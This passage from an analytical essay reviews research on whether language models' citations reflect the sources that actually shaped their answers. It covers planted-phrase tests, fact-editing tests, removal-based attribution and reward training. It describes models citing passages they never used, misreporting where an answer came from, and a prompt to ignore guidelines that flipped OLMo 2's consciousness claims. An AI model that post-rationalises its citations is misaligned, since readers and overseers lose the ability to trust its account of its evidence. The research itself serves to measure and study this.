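| Bridge date | Encyclopaedia | Forum | Forum | Encyclopaedia |
| Bridge date | Forum | Encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia |

An ordinary accuracy test contains only items like those in the first two rows, where both explanations predict the right answer. They predict different answers for the misplaced items. A real model would probably rely partly on register and partly on the learned link. Suppose it names the forum for 40% of the bridge dates it learned from forum posts and for 5% of those it learned from the encyclopaedia, all with correct labels. The 35-point difference measures how much the link affects its answers. The difference would be zero if the model relied only on register, and close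 to 100 points if it relied only on the link.

The swapped labels test whether the model has any trace of a fact's origin apart from the label. If it names the forum for a date that appeared only in an encyclopaedia in its training data, it is repeating the label, and its answer is only as reliable as the developer's records. The researchers would have to choose which documents to swap at random, because if every forum post carried the encyclopaedia label and vice versa, a model that relied on register would learn the reversed rule. In the last row, both explanations predict the same false answer, so only a model with some other trace of the fact's origin would name the forum.

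A further version could test whether the labelled document taught the fact. The model would first be trained on many unlabelled forum posts that give the bridge's date, then on a single labelled encyclopaedia article that also gives it. The model might later cite the article. If a model retrained without the article still gave the right date, the citation would name a real training document that supports the answer, even though the answer didn't depend on it.

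### Checking a model's account of itself against its training data

Researchers can also look for the origin of models' statements about themselves when the training data is public. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, did this for claims about consciousness. The study used Pythia and OLMo 2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, at 66 points during pretraining and, for OLMo 2, after each later stage of training.

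Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the training collections. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, on which Pythia trained. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers used to fine-tune OLMo 2.

The model's behaviour changed at the same stage. Šekrst measured the probability that OLMo 2 would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings", expecting it to rise during pretraining because Dolma contains some chatbot transcripts. The probability stayed near zero through four trillion tokens of pretraining, then rose from 0.0013 to 0.246 after fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue.

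The finished model's claims also depended on the prompt. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers, but it said yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Šekrst argues that neither answer is evidence about consciousness, because a report is evidence for a state only if that state helped to produce it.

Likewise, when a model names a source for a fact, the name is evidence of the fact's origin only if that origin helped produce the name. The name can meet this condition if the model learned to link the fact to a source label that appeared beside it in training, but not if the model guessed the source from the text's register.

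Šekrst's comparison shows at which stage of training the change occurred, which is stronger evidence than finding similar phrases in the corpus, but it doesn't show which examples caused the change. Retraining OLMo 2 on the same dialogues without the denials would show whether the model learned to deny consciousness from those denials or from the assistant dialogues more generally.

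## When a model cites passages it was given

Testing whether a passage in the model's input affected its answer doesn't require retraining. An experimenter can delete or edit the passage, run the model again, and compare the two answers. The weights don't change, so there is no variation between training seeds to average out. If the model also decodes greedily, always picking the most probable next token, the same input gives the same answer, so any difference comes from the edit. But an edit can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the fact in question, so these tests still need controls.

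### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) uses the term post-rationalisation for cases in which a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that seems to fit. The citation may be correct, but it isn't faithful, because the passage had no causal effect on the claim.

Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of faithfulness. The first is to change the relevant information in the cited document. A model that relied on that information should then either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from memory. The second is to add irrelevant text. If the answer stays the same, the citations should too. They ran only the second test, arguing that the first would require a better understanding of the model's internal process, since a model can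 give the same answer by a different route.

### What "up to 57%" counts

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered 1,444 real search questions, each with five short Wikipedia extracts. For each test, they took a phrase, typically about four tokens long, that the model had cited a document for and added it to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for the same phrase.

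For example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Wallat and colleagues added the words "Carl Weathers" to an extract about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that extract as well as the two documents it had cited before.

| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
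|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% is therefore the share of altered documents that the model cited, in the condition where this happened most often, counting only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared. Counting all answers, it is 39%. It isn't the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that are unfaithful, because ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes this mistake when it reports that up to 57% of citations in current RAG systems are post-rationalised. The wording of the original abstract makes this misreading easy.

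The *Rocky* example also shows that a false citation can appear beside genuine ones. Command R+ often cites several documents for one phrase, so it can add the Nixon extract without dropping the sources it used.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered documents were enough for the model to produce the answer. Given only the altered document, the model repeated the original phrase 14% to 21% of the time, compared with at least 30% when given documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the altered documents didn't contain the claim. This is probably right, but the check is noisy, since the model usually failed to repeat the phrase even with its original sources.

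### Four words that move a citation

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a stricter format, in which every sentence had to end with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence and added them to a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence.

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned the Joker but not Ledger or the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in its input.

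To find out how often the planted words cause such a change, they took the rate at which the model cites a passage with the words and subtracted the rate at which it cites the same passage without them. They call the difference the attributable rate. When they planted words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the rate without planting was zero by definition, because removing the words restores the original input, in which the model didn't cite the passage. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, which all use Wikipedia, and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web text.

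The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the original answer cited, so the model cited them 100% of the time without planting. After planting, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, so the planted words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points. Without the control, the rate after planting would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

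Several differences could explain why these rates are well below 57%. The model was smaller, the altered passage had to replace the original citation instead of being added alongside it, and Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases in which the planted words didn't reappear. Their summary that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful needs the same caution as the 57%, because it measures how often a citation follows planted words, not how often ordinary citations misreport their source.

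### What a moved citation shows

A moved citation shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. In the Ledger example, the model could have taken the name from passage 1 both times and, on the second run, chosen the citation by matching words. Its original citation would then have been faithful and its new one unfaithful. The model could also have answered from memory and used neither passage, which would give the same experimental result.

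To separate these possibilities, one could remove or change the statement about Ledger in passage 1. If the answer changed, the model needed that passage. If it didn't, the model might have used memory, another passage, or both.

The new citation isn't always clearly wrong either, because a reader might take a passage about the Joker to support the answer once the words "Heath Ledger plays the" follow it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, but they didn't check by hand how often this was the case. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so the model may have been responding partly to where the words were.

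### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. All four models received the same five passages and instructions. The table shows how often the citation followed the planted words.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
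|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The only statistically significant difference from the base model was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. This fits the training, which never rewarded the agents for citing the right passage. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so it might have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also couldn't search for themselves in the study, though they had in training.

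### Changing a fact throughout the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's claims came from the retrieved passages or from memory by changing a fact in the passages. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original. They discarded most cases in which it gave both or neither.

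In one test, researchers changed the date of the first iPhone in the passages to 1967, and the model answered that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. This answer is false, but it came from the passages. In another test, the passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

Abbas and colleagues tested six models on 800 questions each. Their headline rates cover only claims that had a replaceable number and a clear result.

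| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages, so a reader can learn almost nothing about a claim's source from whether it has a citation. The two smallest models often left out citations altogether.

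The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The table above used shifts of 18 to 40 years. With shifts of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Models are more likely to reject a date that is obviously wrong. Abbas and colleagues say the test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider the smallest shifts the closest approximation to provenance.

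Even with small shifts, the test can mislabel the source of the original answer in both directions. A model might take "1037" from a passage and later reject "1866" because it has memorized the true date. The test would then count a claim from the passages as one from memory. It could also count a claim from memory as one from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it followed the false passages for 191 of them. In those cases the original answer might have come from memory, with the model switching to the passages only when they disagreed. This is the redundancy problem again, with the model's memory as one of the sources, because memory and the passages agree before the edit and either could be enough to produce the answer.

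### An editing error and a model that noticed

The first version of this experiment produced much higher rates. Abbas and colleagues had replaced the numbers in each passage's text but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might therefore have 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. The test wrongly counted such answers as coming from memory.

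They found the error when human checks disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. They then changed the titles too and excluded cases where the number appeared in the question. The rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. This kind of test therefore requires changing the fact everywhere it appears in the model's input.

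In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but also mentioned the one from its training and added that the source seemed wrong. For example, when the edited passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the date but added that it seemed unusually high. The 7-billion-parameter model did this only once.

Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, since the model did report the false number. Excluding them would raise the 14-billion-parameter model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither choice is clearly right, because the model drew on both sources. If larger models notice false passages more often, their results will be harder to interpret, but Abbas and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

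### Why checking for support isn't enough

Many systems check citations with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether a low entailment score could identify claims a language model made from memory.

They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC used in membership inference. Here it is the probability that a random memory claim gets a more suspicious score than a random passage claim, so guessing again gives 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B had 35 memory claims and about 390 passage claims, or about 13,650 pairs. An AUROC of 0.79 would mean that a method ranks 79% of those pairs correctly.

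The entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues give a good explanation of why the check fails in ordinary use. They say that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes.

But it doesn't explain the result of this test. The entailment model scored the claims against the edited passages, which contradicted the memory claims. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory claims cited a passage containing the number in the answer, compared with 96.5% of the cited passage claims. A careful check for support should have separated the two groups easily, but the entailment model gave the memory claims slightly higher average support. It apparently gave little weight to the changed number, perhaps because the rest of the passage still matched. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of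 the entailment model as well as a limit of checking support.

### Removing passages

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, measures influence by removing parts of the input. As *AttriBoT* (2024) describes it, ContextCite randomly chooses which sources to keep, runs the model on what remains, and records the probability p of the original response. It does this many times, then fits the formula

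$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_j w_jv_j,$$

where v_j is 1 if source j is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight w_j is the source's score. The fitting method, called Lasso, favours solutions in which most weights are zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sources. A sum of separate effects is a simplification, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that such formulas often predict the effects of removals well.

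Removing several sources at once helps when two passages state the same fact. Suppose either A or B alone is enough for the answer. The numbers below are invented values of the left side of the formula, where 4 means a probability of about 98% and −4 means about 2%.

| Passages in the input | Model doesn't remember the fact | Model remembers the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 4 |
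| B only | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | −4 | 4 |

Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so each would get a score of zero. If the model can't state the fact without A or B, fitting the formula to all four rows gives each passage a weight of 4, before Lasso shrinks them. If it can, both weights are zero. Random removals can therefore reveal redundancy between passages, but not between the passages and what the model learned in training.

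A claim that the model remembers may have a low removal score even if the model followed the passage. This helps explain why removal did poorly in Abbas and colleagues' comparison. Removing passages one at a time gave an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51 with 64 random removals per claim. Abbas and colleagues add that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer, whereas changing the number forces the model to choose between two. ContextCite may still succeed at its intended task of predicting how removing parts of the input affects a response.

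Removing passages to test their influence can also make too many of them look influential. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) asked a small model whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model's citations passed their check, but one cited passage had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited passages shifted the output. However, their measure counts any change in wording or citations as influence, and removing an irrelevant passage can change an answer's wording without changing its meaning. The measure also sets its threshold so that about half of the passages usually count as influential. They didn't measure influence across their 7,405 test questions because it would have taken about 11 runs per question.

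### Comparing answers with and without the passages

The best results in Abbas and colleagues' comparison came from measuring the model's word probabilities with all the passages present and then with none. Suppose a model gives "1037" a probability of 70% without the passages and 95% with them. The passages added little, so the number may have come from memory. If the probability rises from 1% to 95%, the number probably came from the passages.

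Abbas and colleagues mainly used the change in entropy at the number in question. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and high when many are about equally likely. The average AUROC was 0.79, and it was the same with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li et al., 2026) uses this divergence to trace responses to parts of the input. When Abbas and colleagues instead averaged the change in probability over the whole sentence, the AUROC fell to 0.67, because most words in a sentence give little evidence of where the number came from.

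The probabilities with the passages present were almost useless on their own, because once the model has read the number, it assigns that number a high probability whether or not it could have produced it without the passages.

For the same reason, the comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Of the 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could give the number without the passages, 13.2% counted as coming from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 for which it couldn't. Much of the method's success comes from separating these two groups. Among the claims the model already knew, the AUROC fell to 0.65.

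The method is also less useful in practice than 0.79 suggests. Abbas and colleagues knew which number they had changed, but an ordinary user doesn't know which part of an answer to check. When the researchers scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Claims from memory are also rare, and for every model and every number of flags they tried, more than half of the flagged claims had come from the passages.

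Their comparison left out methods that use the model's internal states, which might do better. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for example, finds the words in an answer that are sensitive to the input, then links those words to the passages that contributed to them.

### What happens inside the model when it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They ran the model on the same question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of similar structure. They then copied internal states from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

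$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}}-D_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

D is the difference between the model's raw scores for an opening bracket and a full stop. A score of 1 means the copied state fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

One important state was at the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying it could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question when the same name appears in the document, and that this mark later makes it more likely to cite. The state at the answer itself, "Kampala", wasn't among the most decisive. They conclude that whether the model cites may depend on a separate process that matches names, rather than on how it found the answer.

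This fits Khan and Bhuyan's finding that a few matching words can move a citation. But the relevant document contained both the name and the answer, while the unrelated one seems to have contained neither, so the comparison doesn't fully separate matching a name from recognising support. A document that names Uganda without giving its capital would help separate the two, like the lookalike documents in tests of training data. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't test whether the two processes share components.

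They did show that the components they found affect citing. Strengthening them restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. A developer could use this to make a model cite more or less often, but that doesn't make its answers depend more on the passages.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources and answer questions. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples, then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model only for correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims that were uncited or unsupported by the evidence they cited from 16.5% to 31.8%.

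The alternative gave credit for a correct answer only if an entailment model judged that every claim in the explanation was supported by the evidence it cited. It also rewarded stronger support and relevant searches, and penalised searching too often. With this training, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%.

These figures measure whether the cited passages support the answers, not whether the model used the passages to produce them. Chen and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the search results by replacing them with results for unrelated questions.

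| Training | Accuracy with the real results | Accuracy with unrelated results |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% |
| Rewarded for correct and supported answers | 75.1% | 58.5% |

The model rewarded only for correct answers lost 5 points, while the one also rewarded for support lost 17. Rewarding support seems to have made the answers depend more on the search results, even though the reward didn't test for this directly. The losses are approximate because the accuracies with real results appear to be averages over the full benchmarks, while the others come from a sample of 800 questions. This doesn't affect the difference between 69.4% and 58.5%.

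Irrelevant results might also disrupt the answers of a model that has learned to rely on its evidence, but this wouldn't show that the model uses the right passage when the results are relevant. Replacing only the cited passages, and then only the uncited ones, would show whether the citations identify the evidence that affected the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce support but not causal faithfulness.

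The rise in unsupported claims is compatible with Khan and Bhuyan's finding that similar training barely changed citing behaviour. Chen and colleagues let their models search and then measured support for the models' claims, whereas Khan and Bhuyan fixed the passages and measured how often a citation followed planted words. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation moves. This might make models harder to mislead when they cite, but a model could learn to ignore planted words while still answering from memory.

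### What a reader can conclude from a correct citation

A reader who finds the claim in a reliable cited passage has good reason to believe it, even if the model answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they say that a passage can't confirm a claim the model didn't get from it.

A reader can't conclude from the citations that the model weighed the evidence fairly. A model that starts with an answer and looks for a passage to support it may ignore passages that contradict it. The uncited passages are also worth reading when the claim is important.

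A correct citation also doesn't show that the answer will change when the source does. Suppose a company changes the refund period in its policy document from 30 days to 28. A chatbot that had been giving 30 days from memory, while correctly citing the document, might keep giving 30 days and cite the new version. Someone who controls the documents can check for this in advance by changing the number slightly wherever it appears, including in titles, and asking again. If the chatbot gives the new number, its answer can follow the document on that point.
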